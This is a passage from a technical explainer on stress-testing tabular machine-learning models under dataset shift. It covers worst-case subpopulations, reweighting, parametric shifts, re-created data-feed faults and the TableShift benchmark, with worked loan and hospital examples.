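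Li and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows, even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly. They also derive a confidence interval, which widens quickly as α falls. With 1,000 test rows and α = 0.2, the estimate for the loan model depends on 200 outcomes, and random variation in those outcomes alone gives an interval of about 25% ± 6 points. At α = 0.05, only 50 outcomes remain, and the margin doubles to 12 points.

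*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) uses a similar correction, but it estimates the cut-off η on the fitting data and applies it to the evaluation rows, whereas Li and colleagues solve for η on the evaluation rows. Li and colleagues object that reusing the cut-off adds an error that the correction doesn't remove, and that the proof claiming otherwise is wrong. The objection seems stronger against the proof than against the estimator. Because η minimises the formula, a small error in η should barely change the result, provided that expected losses vary smoothly and do not bunch at the cut-off. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which tests for subgroups whose performance has decayed the most, still recommends corrected estimates because uncorrected ones do not give valid tests.

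Li and colleagues tried their method on 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between people. Earlier research had found that a linear model predicts the dose as well as more complicated models, but only on average. Li and colleagues compared two linear models with boosted trees and a random forest, and let subpopulations depend on every feature. They considered subpopulations as small as α = 5%, the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. Even at that size, the linear models did about as well as the others, which supports choosing the simpler model. However, all four models did badly on their worst subpopulations, with squared errors up to six times their average.

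### Holding some variables fixed

The worst subpopulation may differ from the original in every respect at once, while an auditor often has one particular change in mind. Subbaswamy and colleagues let the user sort the variables into three sets. The immutable variables keep their distribution. The mutable variables may change their distribution among people with the same immutable values. All remaining variables follow from these two sets as they did before. In symbols, with Z for the immutable variables, M for the mutable ones and V for the rest,

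P(Z, M, V) = P(Z) P(M|Z) P(V|M, Z)

and only the middle factor may change. The selection must keep a share α of the people at each value of Z, so the single cut-off η becomes a function η(Z), with a separate cut-off for each kind of person.

In the broker example, suppose employment type is immutable and the use of a broker is mutable. At α = 0.5, the worst selection keeps exactly the applicants who used a broker in both employment groups. The error rate is 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 12% = 16.6%. This is lower than the unrestricted 17.2%, and it estimates how the model would perform if all applications came through brokers and the mix of employment stayed the same, which the lender might actually want to know.

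PiML's immutable features have a similar purpose, but PiML fixes only the share of rows from each bin and then ranks the rows by realised loss. Subbaswamy and colleagues rank by expected loss. They can also make the outcome itself immutable, which keeps the scenario from filling up with defaulters and extends the test to some concept shifts. If the mutable variable is a model input and its link with the outcome changes, P(Y|X) changes too. Their hospital experiment studies a shift of this kind.

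### Hospital A and Hospital B

The experiment concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors order blood tests partly because they already suspect an illness, so knowing that a doctor ordered a test helps a model predict sepsis, even without the result. This clue is weaker at a hospital that tests more patients.

Subbaswamy and colleagues had records of 278,947 emergency-department visits over four years at Hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. They trained a random forest on vital signs, laboratory results, demographics and indicators of missing tests, and kept 10,000 patients for evaluation. They treated test orders as mutable and age, sex and sepsis status as immutable, so the scenarios could change whom doctors tested but not who was ill. Because a test order is a yes-or-no variable, many patients had identical expected losses, so they added a tiny amount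 of random noise to break the ties.

As α fell, the estimated worst-case accuracy fell and the proportion of patients with a test order rose. That proportion was 11% at Hospital A overall and reached 23% in the worst-case selection at α = 0.39. Hospital B, a second hospital in the same network, also had a rate of 23%. It had 96,574 recorded visits and patients of similar age and sex. If test ordering was the only difference that mattered, accuracy at Hospital B should have been no lower than the worst-case estimate for α = 0.39.

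The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy there was close to the worst-case estimate, well within the 95% confidence interval. The drop was small even though the testing rate had doubled. The correlation between sepsis and test orders also weakened as α fell, so Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively.

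The agreement is encouraging because the estimate used only the testing rate from Hospital B. But it is early evidence, from one model and one pair of hospitals. It is also weaker support than it seems, because the theory predicts only a minimum accuracy, and any higher accuracy would also have been consistent with it. Sepsis was also more common at Hospital B, at 2.8%. A model that never predicted sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at Hospital A and 97.2% accurate at Hospital B, a loss of 0.7 points unrelated to test orders. When the total drop is small, a difference of that size could account for much of it.

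Li and colleagues report a different kind of check, on four models that classify land use in satellite images. All four were around 60% accurate on images from before 2014, but one, built on the image-and-text model CLIP, did clearly better than the others on the worst subpopulations, defined by details such as location, date and cloud cover. On images from 2016 to 2018 it was 56% accurate, against 51% to 53% for the others, and it also did best in Africa, the hardest region. Choosing by the worst-case curve on the older images would have selected this model, while choosing by average loss would have selected a different one. With only four models, however, a correct choice could be luck.

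### The smallest change that does the damage

So far the auditor has chosen the size of a shift and calculated the damage, but it is often more natural to start with the damage. A lender that can tolerate an error rate of up to 16%, for example, may want to know how far its applicant population would have to shift before the model's error rate exceeded that limit.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the effect of a change in the mix of groups depends on how far the group shares move, how much the groups' risks differ, and whether the move is towards the riskier groups. With two groups, the change in error is the change in share multiplied by the gap between the groups' error rates. The loan model's gap is 15 points, so for its error to rise 3 points, from 13% to 16%, the self-employed share must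 rise from 20% to 40%, an increase of 3/15, or 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues express the same limit as a share of the population. Their certificate α* is the smallest share α at which the worst-case loss is still tolerable. Here it is 0.5, and a more robust model has a lower α*.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, generalise the question to changes in the rows themselves. Their criterion comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Each row z, consisting of features and an outcome, starts with a weight of 1. An imagined adversary may move the row to z′, change its weight to w, or do both, as long as the weights still average 1. The cost for each row is

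θ₁ · w · d(z, z′) + θ₂ · φ(w)

where d is the squared distance between the old and new features. Changing the outcome has infinite cost. The function φ penalises changes in weight, and one choice is φ(w) = w ln w − w + 1, which is zero at w = 1. The stability of the model at risk level r is the lowest average cost at which the weighted average loss reaches r. A higher value means a more stable model.

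The constant θ₁ penalizes moving rows, and θ₂ penalizes reweighting them. When θ₁ is infinite, the adversary can only reweight. To reach 16% error in the loan model by changing the mix of employment, it gives each self-employed applicant a weight of 2 and each salaried applicant a weight of 0.75. The average penalty is θ₂ × (0.2 × 0.386 + 0.8 × 0.034) = 0.105 θ₂.

A smaller perturbation is enough, however, because Blanchet and colleagues apply the criterion to the realised loss of each row. The adversary can simply increase the weight of the 130 wrong predictions until they make up 16% of the total. The size of this perturbation is only 0.0037 times θ₂, about a twenty-eighth of the previous one, but it brings back the noise problem of worst-sample selection. An auditor who wants to know how far the mix of applicants must change should replace the realised loss with μ(x).

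When θ₁ is finite, the criterion also counts edits to people's files, which belong to robustness and adversarial testing. In the preprint *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet and colleagues trained models on 2,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and evaluated them on another 2,000. They compared a neural network trained in the ordinary way with two trained for robustness. Adversarial training, which prepares a model for altered features, gave the most stable network when the criterion penalised edits lightly. A method that emphasises high-loss rows did best when it penalised reweighting lightly. Both were more stable than the ordinary network, but neither was best against both kinds of change, so a single stability score would hide a difference that the auditor needs to know about. They also report that the estimates become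 noisier as the criterion approaches pure reweighting.

They then allowed only one feature to change at a time and measured how small a shift in each could raise the error rate to 40%. The indicator for American Indian was the most sensitive feature for the ordinary neural network and the second most sensitive for a logistic regression. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but only 72% for the racial group on which it did worst. Adversarial training aimed at that one indicator raised the worst group's accuracy more than training aimed at all the racial features. The result helps identify where a model needs attention, but it is weaker as a description of a possible population. The cost function does not keep a yes-or-no column at 0 or 1, so the altered data may contain people who could not exist.

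### Groups without a name and populations that never arrive

An auditor who reports that the model fails on "the worst 10%" will be asked who those people are. This can be hard to answer because the group is selected by a cut-off on predicted loss, which may depend on dozens of features at once. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called AFISP, which finds the worst subpopulation as before, then trains a second classifier, made of short readable rules, to tell its members from everyone else.

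AFISP was applied to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 admissions to five hospitals and 91 features that could define a subgroup. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 on the worst 5%. From the worst 10%, AFISP extracted 13 subgroups with significantly poor performance. Of these, the model performed worst on the 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81. Nine of the 13 descriptions combined two or more features, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them.

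The rules only loosely describe the original selection. At a setting that caught 80% of the patients in the worst 10%, they correctly excluded 86% of the others. Since the others are nine times as numerous, about 60% of the patients matching the rules would lie outside the worst subpopulation. The readable groups therefore need their own scores, which AFISP provides, and the worst-case figure should not be used instead. The study applies the approach used earlier at Hospitals A and B but does not repeat that check. All five hospitals belong to one network, and Subbaswamy and colleagues could not validate the subgroups on data from outside it.

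The harder objection is that the worst subpopulation may never occur. This matters little when the result is good. If W(0.5) is 16% and a lender can tolerate 16%, every subpopulation of at least half its market is acceptable, and the auditor need not ask which of them are likely. When the result is bad, the auditor has to judge whether the subpopulation is plausible before treating the figure as a forecast. Making some variables immutable helps, because it rules out changes that nobody expects.

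A model's error can also exceed the worst-case ceiling, which holds only while P(Y|X) stays the same for the features that define the subpopulations. When defaults doubled in the label-shift example, the self-employed share rose only from 20% to 25%, a change that fits within α = 0.8. The ceiling for that α is 13.75%, but the model's error rose to 21%. The ceiling also doesn't cover people missing from the data. A lender has outcomes only for the applicants it accepted, so μ is an average over those applicants. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) corrects for this kind of selection and for covariate shift together. On intensive-care records, its estimates tracked the true risk more closely than those of methods that handle only one of the two. The method evaluates a model on a particular target population, which the auditor must specify first.

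## Scenarios that state the change in advance

Searching for the 20% of applicants on whom a model performs worst shows where the model is weak, but not what would have to happen for those applicants to make up the lender's whole market. An auditor can also start with a change that the lender may expect, such as older applicants or higher debt-to-income ratios, or one it may worry about, such as a broken data feed, and build a dataset that shows the change. The hard part is finding outcomes for this dataset, because the recorded outcomes belong to the original applicants, and an altered applicant might have repaid differently.

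### Reweighting labelled rows

The safest method leaves every row as it is and changes only how much each one counts. If P is the original distribution of features and Q the one the auditor wants, a row with features x gets the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

and the loss on the scenario is the weighted average Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on row i.

For the move from 20% to 50% self-employed, the weights are again 2.5 for the self-employed and 0.625 for everyone else, and the weighted error is again 17.5%. The labels are real repayment records. Everything within each employment group stays fixed, including incomes, ages and default rates.

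Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, because fewer rows carry most of the total. The usual summary is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish proposed in 1965:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (200 × 2.5² + 800 × 0.625²) = 640, so the 1,000 weighted rows give about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. If the self-employed share is raised to 90%, the effective sample size falls to 246.

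The formula is only a guide to precision. It assumes that the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome being averaged, as noted in *balance* (2023), which presents a Python package for reweighting survey samples. In the loan example they are correlated, because the heavily weighted group also has more errors. An effective sample size of 640 implies a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, but the true figure is 1.6. The gap can be larger, and the formula can either overstate or understate the standard error. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three shifts with the same effective sample size. The variance of the prediction intervals' coverage matched the formula under one shift, but was 12% higher than the formula implies under another and 27% lower under the third. *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling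 Tests* (2026) uses the same formula to compare weighted samples, but cautions that it is not a general estimator of variance. An auditor can avoid the problem by computing the standard error directly from the weighted losses.

Shifting many features at once reduces the effective sample size much more than shifting a few. Suppose ten unrelated yes-or-no features each move from 20% to 50%. Each shift multiplies the effective sample size by 0.64, and 0.64¹⁰ is about 0.012, so 1,000 rows have an effective sample size of only about 12. The weights in this example are exact, so estimating them better would not help. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) reports the same pattern in experiments on adapting models to new populations. Even with the true weights, effective sample sizes could be very small, and this seemed to explain most of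 the poor results. Selecting fewer features tended to raise the effective sample size. An auditor should therefore weight only on the two or three features that the event would change.

Like PiML's selections, reweighted data contain only cases already in the test set. If the test set has no self-employed applicants under 25, reweighting cannot test the model on them.

### Shifting one conditional distribution

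Many events change how one variable depends on others. A lender might start paying brokers more, for example, so that more applicants of every kind come through a broker. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe such events with a small number of parameters. They write the joint distribution as a product of conditional distributions, change one or more of these, and keep the others. For a yes-or-no variable W that depends on variables Z, the simplest change adds a constant δ to the log-odds:

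ln(p / (1 − p)) becomes ln(p / (1 − p)) + δ

where p is the probability that W is "yes" given Z. A row's weight is the new probability of its actual value of W divided by the old one. The rows and labels are still the recorded ones.

In the broker example from the previous section, half of each employment group uses a broker, so the log-odds of using one are zero. Setting δ = 1 raises the share to 73%. Applicants with a broker get a weight of 1.46 and the rest get 0.54. The model is wrong for 16.6% of the applicants with a broker and 9.4% of those without, so its overall error rises from 13% to 14.7%. If only the self-employed respond to the change, the auditor applies δ = 1 to them alone, and the overall error is 13.9%.

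Log-odds keep changes in different variables on a comparable scale. Thams and colleagues point out that adding 10 percentage points is a modest change to a probability of 60% but a drastic one to a probability of 0.01%. Each overall rate corresponds to exactly one δ, so the auditor can choose a rate instead of thinking in log-odds. For example, an auditor who expects brokers to handle 80% of applications can work backwards to δ = 1.39.

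The choice of what to hold fixed matters as much as the size of the change. Thams and colleagues give the example of a hospital that orders more laboratory tests. If the analyst holds the age distribution fixed within the tested and untested groups, reweighting changes the age distribution of all patients, which a new testing policy could not cause. The reweighting can be computed whether or not the factorisation follows the causes, but the resulting scenario could occur only if it does.

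A simulation of such a hospital shows how an auditor might narrow a scenario down with a doctor's help. Half the patients are sick, doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, and a model that uses the tests is 75% accurate. With no limit on how testing may change, the worst-case accuracy is 16%, but this requires doctors to test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The selection method of Subbaswamy and colleagues reaches the same absurd case at any subpopulation share α below 0.27. Thams and colleagues then limit how far testing of the sick can move relative to testing of the healthy, which raises the worst case to 50%, when doctors test nobody. If testing can change only by the same δ for everyone and fall by no more than 20 percentage points, the worst case is 69%. The model is the same throughout, so the difference between 16% and 69% comes entirely from which changes in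 testing the auditor considers possible.

#### When the weights become unstable

Continuous variables are harder to shift than yes-or-no variables. If a feature follows a normal distribution and its mean moves by δ standard deviations, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of e^(δ²). Suppose applicants' ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years. Raising the mean age by 10 years reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 rows to about 368, and raising it by 20 years reduces it to about 18.

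For small shifts, Thams and colleagues offer an approximation that needs no weights:

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + aδ + ½bδ²

The coefficient a is the average covariance between the loss and the shifted variable among rows with the same Z, and b is a similar covariance between the loss and the variable's squared deviation from its mean. In the broker example, a is 1.8 points and b is zero. At δ = 1 the formula gives 14.8%, close to the exact 14.7%. At δ = 4 it gives 20.2%, which is impossible because the error would be 16.6% even if every applicant used a broker.

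The main experiment used synthetic photographs of faces, but the shifts were in yes-or-no attributes such as baldness and lipstick, with 31 parameters in all. A classifier that predicts gender was 91.2% accurate before any shift. Over 100 simulations, a search with the approximation found shifts that lowered this to 87.4% on average. A search with weights found milder shifts, under which the true accuracy averaged 88.9%, but it estimated the accuracy at 82.1%. The two methods were about equally accurate when they estimated the loss under the same fixed shift. The weighted search probably underestimated accuracy because it favoured shifts whose estimates happened to be too low, much as picking the worst of ten clusters exaggerates a weakness. An auditor who states one shift in advance avoids this error.

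The method covers only variables that appear in the data. Thams and colleagues warn that a good worst-case result offers little reassurance if the specified shifts don't include the change that actually occurs.

### Moving a feature to a new mean

Reweighting can only make existing older applicants more common, so to represent a population older than almost anyone in the data, the auditor has to change the rows. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) sets a target mean for a feature and looks for the dataset closest to the original that has that mean. Closeness is measured by the squared Wasserstein distance, which is the average squared distance that the rows move. Blanchet and colleagues' stability criterion also moves rows, but it starts from a level of damage rather than a target mean.

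The solution for raising a mean is to move every row by the same amount, because squaring the distances penalizes one long move more than several short ones with the same total length. To raise the mean age by 5 years, every applicant becomes 5 years older and the other columns stay the same. Monteiro and Loubes also derive solutions for other constraints, such as a target for the average product of two features.

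No one has observed whether these older applicants would repay, and Monteiro and Loubes state that they cannot compute accuracy or any other error metric without true labels. They instead measure the share of positive predictions and the share of predictions that change. Neither measure shows that the model has degraded, since a changed prediction may be correct.

Monteiro and Loubes tested classifiers on the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 people and records whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. They shifted the mean of one feature at a time in steps, down to its 5% quantile and up to its 95% quantile. Shifting age or years of education changed nearly 10% of the predictions. As the mean age rose, the share of people predicted to have a high income peaked around middle age. That share kept rising under entropic projection, an alternative that reaches the same mean by reweighting.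 Monteiro and Loubes consider the peak more realistic.

Their claim that the altered data remain plausible is harder to accept for large shifts. If the mean age is 40 and the 95% quantile is 65, the furthest step adds 25 years to every applicant's age, so an 80-year-old becomes 105. The problem is worse for yes-or-no columns. Moving the self-employed share from 20% to 50% would add 0.3 to every row, giving a salaried applicant a value of 0.3 instead of 0. The method works best for modest shifts in continuous features, as a check on which features drive the predictions.

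Monteiro and Loubes also show that a chosen shift can make a model look better. Raising everyone's capital gains by the same amount moved the ratio of women's to men's positive prediction rates towards 1, so the same classifier looked fairer. An auditor should therefore ask who chose a scenario and why.

### Searching for different-looking splits

Sometimes the auditor expects a change but cannot name the variable that will change. In 2025, Deeva, Amerkhanova and Kropacheva proposed naming a property of the whole dataset instead, in *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts*. One such property is the mutual information between the features and the outcome, which measures how much the features reveal about the outcome. An evolutionary algorithm tries many ways of dividing the data into training and test sets and keeps those that differ most in the chosen property,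 while trying to preserve the proportion of each outcome. The rows and labels are real, but the model must be refitted on each new training set. The result therefore reflects a way of building models more than the particular model a bank is about to use.

Deeva and colleagues had real shifted data for five datasets, so they could check the splits against the performance that followed. They used the F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. The results for XGBoost, in which the summary-based column gives the worst score across the five summaries they tried, were:

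| Dataset | Random split | Summary-based split | MMD split | Real shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.832 | 0.749 | 0.335 | 0.633 |
| Taxi | 0.778 | 0.592 | 0.564 | 0.655 |
| Income | 0.716 | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.488 |
| California | 0.869 | 0.831 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| Accidents | 0.863 | 0.725 | 0.673 | 0.730 |

Random splits were too optimistic on all five datasets, by 16 points on average. Splits based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general measure of the distance between two samples, were off by 13 points on average. Summary-based splits were off by 8, but were still about 9 to 12 points too optimistic on three datasets. Deeva and colleagues also report smaller gaps, such as 4 points for logistic regression on the taxi data, where the worst split was off by 16. They got these by choosing the summary whose split came closest to the real result, which an auditor without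 the shifted data cannot do.

Splits on mutual information, class concentration and joint entropy consistently lowered performance, while splits on the spread of the features had little effect. Deeva and colleagues conclude that the first group captures concept shift. However, the search itself may create the concept shift by sorting people according to chance differences in their outcomes. Suppose 20% of 1,000 loan applicants default. The search could choose a test part with the same default rate, made up of 40 self-employed applicants who all defaulted and 160 salaried applicants who all repaid. Employment then predicts default perfectly in the test part. In the remaining 800 rows, 25% of the self-employed and 19% of the salaried default, so a model fitted on them would learn almost nothing from employment. All the rows are real, but nobody has proposed an event that would separate the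 applicants in this way.

When splits matched the real shift poorly, Deeva and colleagues generated synthetic rows, with outcomes, whose summary statistics matched those of the target data. On the electricity data, XGBoost scored 0.641 on the synthetic rows and 0.633 on the real target data. On the California data, logistic regression scored 0.636 and 0.742 respectively, a much weaker match. An auditor also needs to know the target's summary statistics in advance, and mutual information with the outcome can't be computed until the outcomes are available.

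### Re-creating a fault in the data feed

A broken data feed changes what the model receives without changing the loan applicants. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates a person's true features from the recorded ones. A population change alters the true features, and the tester can reproduce it by reweighting. A pipeline fault alters only the record, so the tester reproduces the fault on old labelled rows and keeps their outcomes, which are still valid because a database error doesn't affect whether someone defaults.

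Mistaking a recording fault for a change in the population can reverse the result. Suppose a fault records half of the self-employed applicants as salaried, so the recorded self-employed share falls from 20% to 10%. An auditor who treats this as a change in the population and reweights gets an error of 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 10% = 11.5%, an apparent improvement on the original 13%. But if the model predicts repayment for all the misrecorded applicants and 40% of them default, the true error is 0.1 × 25% + 0.1 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 14.5%.

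Leest and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They simulated a drop in listening and, separately, a failed database join that replaced the listening figures with zeros in half the rows. For the drop in listening, reweighting estimated the model's F1 score with an average error of 0.01, while optimal transport, which moves the features and keeps the old labels, had an error of 0.41. For the failed join, optimal transport was more accurate, with an error of 0.05 compared with 0.16 for reweighting.

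A tester can re-create six kinds of fault. For missing values, the tester deletes entries at the observed rate and fills them in as the live system would. For stale data, the tester retrieves an older snapshot of the features. The other faults are failed joins, delayed event streams, changed category mappings and updates that alter several features together. If the population has also changed, the tester reweights the data using only columns that the fault did not affect.

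The experiments introduced artificial faults into 15 real datasets whose populations already differed between the reference and evaluation data. On LendingClub loans with missing values, assuming no change in accuracy gave an average error of 6.7 points. Reweighting alone reduced this to 1.8 points, and combining it with the re-created fault reduced it to 1.5. When the fault changed how features were computed, the errors were 8.6, 2.8 and 1.4 points, respectively. The combination gave the smallest error in most comparisons, but assuming no change did best for the F1 score on the loans with missing values.

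The same approach can estimate how much a repair would improve performance. In a simulated 12-week run of the music model, the join to the user profiles failed for a substantial share of rows in week 6, but repairing it would have improved performance only a little, and less than correcting a payment mapping. In week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled, the estimate missed a sharp fall in performance. Reweighting relies on people with the same values in the weighting columns behaving as before, and in that week they may not have.

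Leest and colleagues designed the method for faults that have already happened, but an auditor could apply the same steps to a fault that the lender worries might happen. Their main results assume that the tester knows which faults occurred. When four faults occurred together, accuracy improved as the tester identified more of them. Leest and colleagues did not test the effect of identifying the wrong fault.

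### Raising every income by 20%

Multiplying every income by 1.2 while keeping the old repayment records can worsen the loan model's score even if the model predicts default rates correctly. Suppose 30% of applicants who earn 40,000 default, as do 20% of those who earn 48,000, and the model predicts exactly these rates. Its Brier score on 100 applicants who earn 40,000 is 0.210. After the edit they appear to earn 48,000, so the model predicts 20%, but the old labels still include 30 defaults and the score worsens to 0.220.

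If these people really received a raise and came to resemble others who earn 48,000, only 20 would default, and the score would improve to 0.160. The edited data show a degradation instead because they pair the new incomes with the old outcomes. The raise might have a smaller effect if higher earners repay for reasons other than their income, in which case the auditor has to estimate that effect before using any label.

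If the auditor assumes that prices rise too, so that people are no better off and default as before, then rents, debts and loan amounts should also rise, but the edit left those columns unchanged. The edit may also make columns inconsistent with each other. For example, an applicant with debts of 16,000 and an income of 40,000 has a debt-to-income ratio of 40%. Raising the income to 48,000 should lower the ratio to 33%, but the ratio column still shows 40%.

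The old labels are clearly right in one case, when a fault inflates the recorded incomes but the applicants' actual incomes haven't changed. The score of 0.220 then correctly measures how the model handles a fault in the data feed.

The other methods avoid mismatched labels by changing the scenario. In the earlier population, 20% have an income of 20,000, 50% have 40,000 and 30% have 60,000. The mean income is 42,000, and a 20% rise brings it to 50,400. Reweighting can reach that mean by changing the shares to 5.6%, 36.8% and 57.6%, which leaves 718 effective rows out of 1,000.

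| Method | Scenario with a mean income of 50,400 | Labels | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or a parametric shift | More applicants from the higher income levels | Recorded | Nobody earns more than 60,000 |
| Moving the mean | Everyone earns 8,400 more | None | No measure of performance |
| Summary-based split | A test part with richer applicants | Recorded | A refitted model |
| Re-created fault | Every recorded income is 20% too high | Recorded | No evidence about real raises |
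| Labels from a second model | Everyone earns 20% more | Predicted | Results depend on the second model |

Only the method in the last row gives a performance figure for a real raise of 20% for everyone. The auditor fits a second model of default on past applicants and uses it to predict outcomes at the new incomes. For applicants whose raise takes them to 48,000, the second model can learn from past applicants with similar incomes, if there are any. For those who move from 60,000 to 72,000, it has to extrapolate beyond every income in the data, and so does the model under test. If both models were fitted to the same records, they may make the same mistake, in which case the test will show no degradation.

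## Splits by place, time and institution

If the table records where and when each loan began, or which institution granted it, an auditor can hold out some places, periods or institutions, have the developer train the model on the rest, and score it on the held-out loans. The outcomes of these loans were observed, so the auditor doesn't need a second model of default to guess them. A reweighted test set also uses observed outcomes, but here the relationship between features and outcome can change too.

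Suppose a lender has 10,000 past loans, 2,000 from each of five regions, and the auditor holds out the north. Of the 8,000 other loans, the developer uses 6,400 for training and 800 for tuning. The model's performance on the last 800 is the in-distribution baseline. Without it, the auditor couldn't tell a model that fails in the north from one that is poor everywhere. If the model is already in use, it has probably learned from all five regions, so the developer has to refit it without the north. The result then describes the refitted model rather than the one in use.

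Which rows to hold out depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, gives the example of two people with the same table of card transactions. One wants to find past frauds that investigators missed. Her new cases come from the same period as her training data, so a random split is right. The other wants to stop frauds as they happen, so he must test on transactions later than all his training data. If a model will serve new hospitals, all rows from the same hospital must stay on the same side of the split, and the same applies to new customers or countries.

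### How TableShift chose its splits

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, applied this design to 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in finance, health, education and public policy. They required each task to have public, real-world data with documented variables, at least three features of mixed types, and at least 1,000 rows. Accuracy also had to differ statistically significantly between the two populations, even for carefully tuned boosted trees.

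That last condition shaped the choice of splits. When the subject suggested an obvious split, Gardner and colleagues kept it if the tuned trees lost at least one percentage point. Otherwise, they searched the literature for a variable that could plausibly shift, held out each of its values in turn, and chose the value with the largest drop. They repeated this until they found a realistic split that lowered performance. For hospital readmission, they compared the ways patients arrive and held out those who came through the emergency room. For sepsis, they first split the data by hospital and found no performance gap, so they trained on patients who had spent up to 47 hours in intensive care and tested on those with longer stays.

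The table lists nine of the tasks. For each, it shows the degradation of the tuned model that did better in validation, either XGBoost or LightGBM (another library for boosted trees). Gardner and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their gaps are negative.

| Task | Held-out group | Outcome rate, baseline → held out | Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in a tutoring system | 10 schools | 69.5% → 43.7% | 34.5 |
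| Arrears on a home-equity credit line | Low credit scores | 25.5% → 56.9% | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | People with disabilities | 22.4% → 63.6% | 14.5 |
| Low graduation rate at a college | Certain types of college | 12.7% → 31.1% | 11.2 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Medicare and Medicaid patients | 8.5% → 12.4% | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Stays over 47 hours | 1.2% → 7.5% | 6.1 |
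| High blood lead in children | Poor households | 2.9% → 8.0% | 5.1 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Southern states | 80.4% → 75.4% | 2.6 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | New England | 32.1% → 39.8% | 1.3 |

The benchmark excluded harmless splits, those where performance did not drop, so the average of these figures would overstate the performance loss from a typical change. This selection resembles picking the worst of ten clusters, but chance plays a smaller part here because most of the test sets are large. An auditor has no reason to discard a harmless split, since a hospital adopting a sepsis model from another hospital would want to know that the model performs just as well after the move.

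### HELOC and childhood lead

The credit task, HELOC, uses 10,459 home-equity lines of credit from a public dataset that the scoring company FICO released for a competition. The outcome is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within the first 24 months. Gardner and colleagues split the borrowers at 63 on an outside firm's risk score, where higher means safer. They took this threshold from a winning competition entry. Borrowers above it supplied 2,220 rows for training, 278 for tuning and 278 for the baseline, and those below it supplied 6,914 test rows. The split resembles the situation of a lender that has accepted only people with good scores and then starts accepting everyone else.

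Twelve models took part. Their results need a comparison with a rule that uses no features at all and predicts that nobody will fall behind:

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 72.7% | 58.2% | 14.5 |
| Plain neural network | 73.4% | 53.8% | 19.6 |
| LightGBM | 64.7% | 42.1% | 22.6 |
| XGBoost and seven others | 74.5% | 43.1% | 31.4 |
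| "Nobody falls behind" | 74.5% | 43.1% | 31.4 |

Eight of the twelve models are exactly as accurate as the rule in both populations, so they probably learned to approve everyone. The 22.6 points that TableShift lists for this task come from LightGBM, which is less accurate than the rule in both populations. The opposite rule, predicting that everyone falls behind, is right for 56.9% of the low scorers, and even CatBoost, the best model on that group, barely beats it. HELOC therefore shows what happens when the outcome rate more than doubles, but very little about whether a pattern learned from safe borrowers also holds for risky ones.

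The held-out test also contains only rows from the held-out group. A lender that lowers its cut-off, however, keeps its old customers, and if a fifth of its borrowers have low scores, CatBoost's accuracy falls only to 0.8 × 72.7% + 0.2 × 58.2% = 69.8%. Leest and colleagues varied the size of the shift when they reused twelve of the TableShift datasets. They drew a reference batch and an evaluation batch from the held-back rows and raised the difference between the two batches in the held-out group's share from 20 to 100 percentage points in five steps.

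The childhood lead task comes from NHANES, a US health survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. The model predicts from interview answers whether a child's blood lead is above 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, so that a cheap questionnaire could help identify which children need a blood test. The training data come from families with incomes of at least 1.3 times the poverty line, and the held-out data come from poorer families. This is a good way to split the data because poor children are more exposed to lead and less likely to be included in medical studies.

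High blood lead occurs in 2.9% of the 1,476 baseline children and 8.0% of the 11,466 held-out children. All twelve models are 97.1% accurate on the baseline group and 92.0% accurate on the held-out group, the same as a rule that never predicts high lead. The 5.1-point drop in accuracy is the difference between the two groups' rates of high lead. A screening tool with these predictions would find almost no children with high lead in either group, and its 97.1% baseline accuracy would hide this failure.

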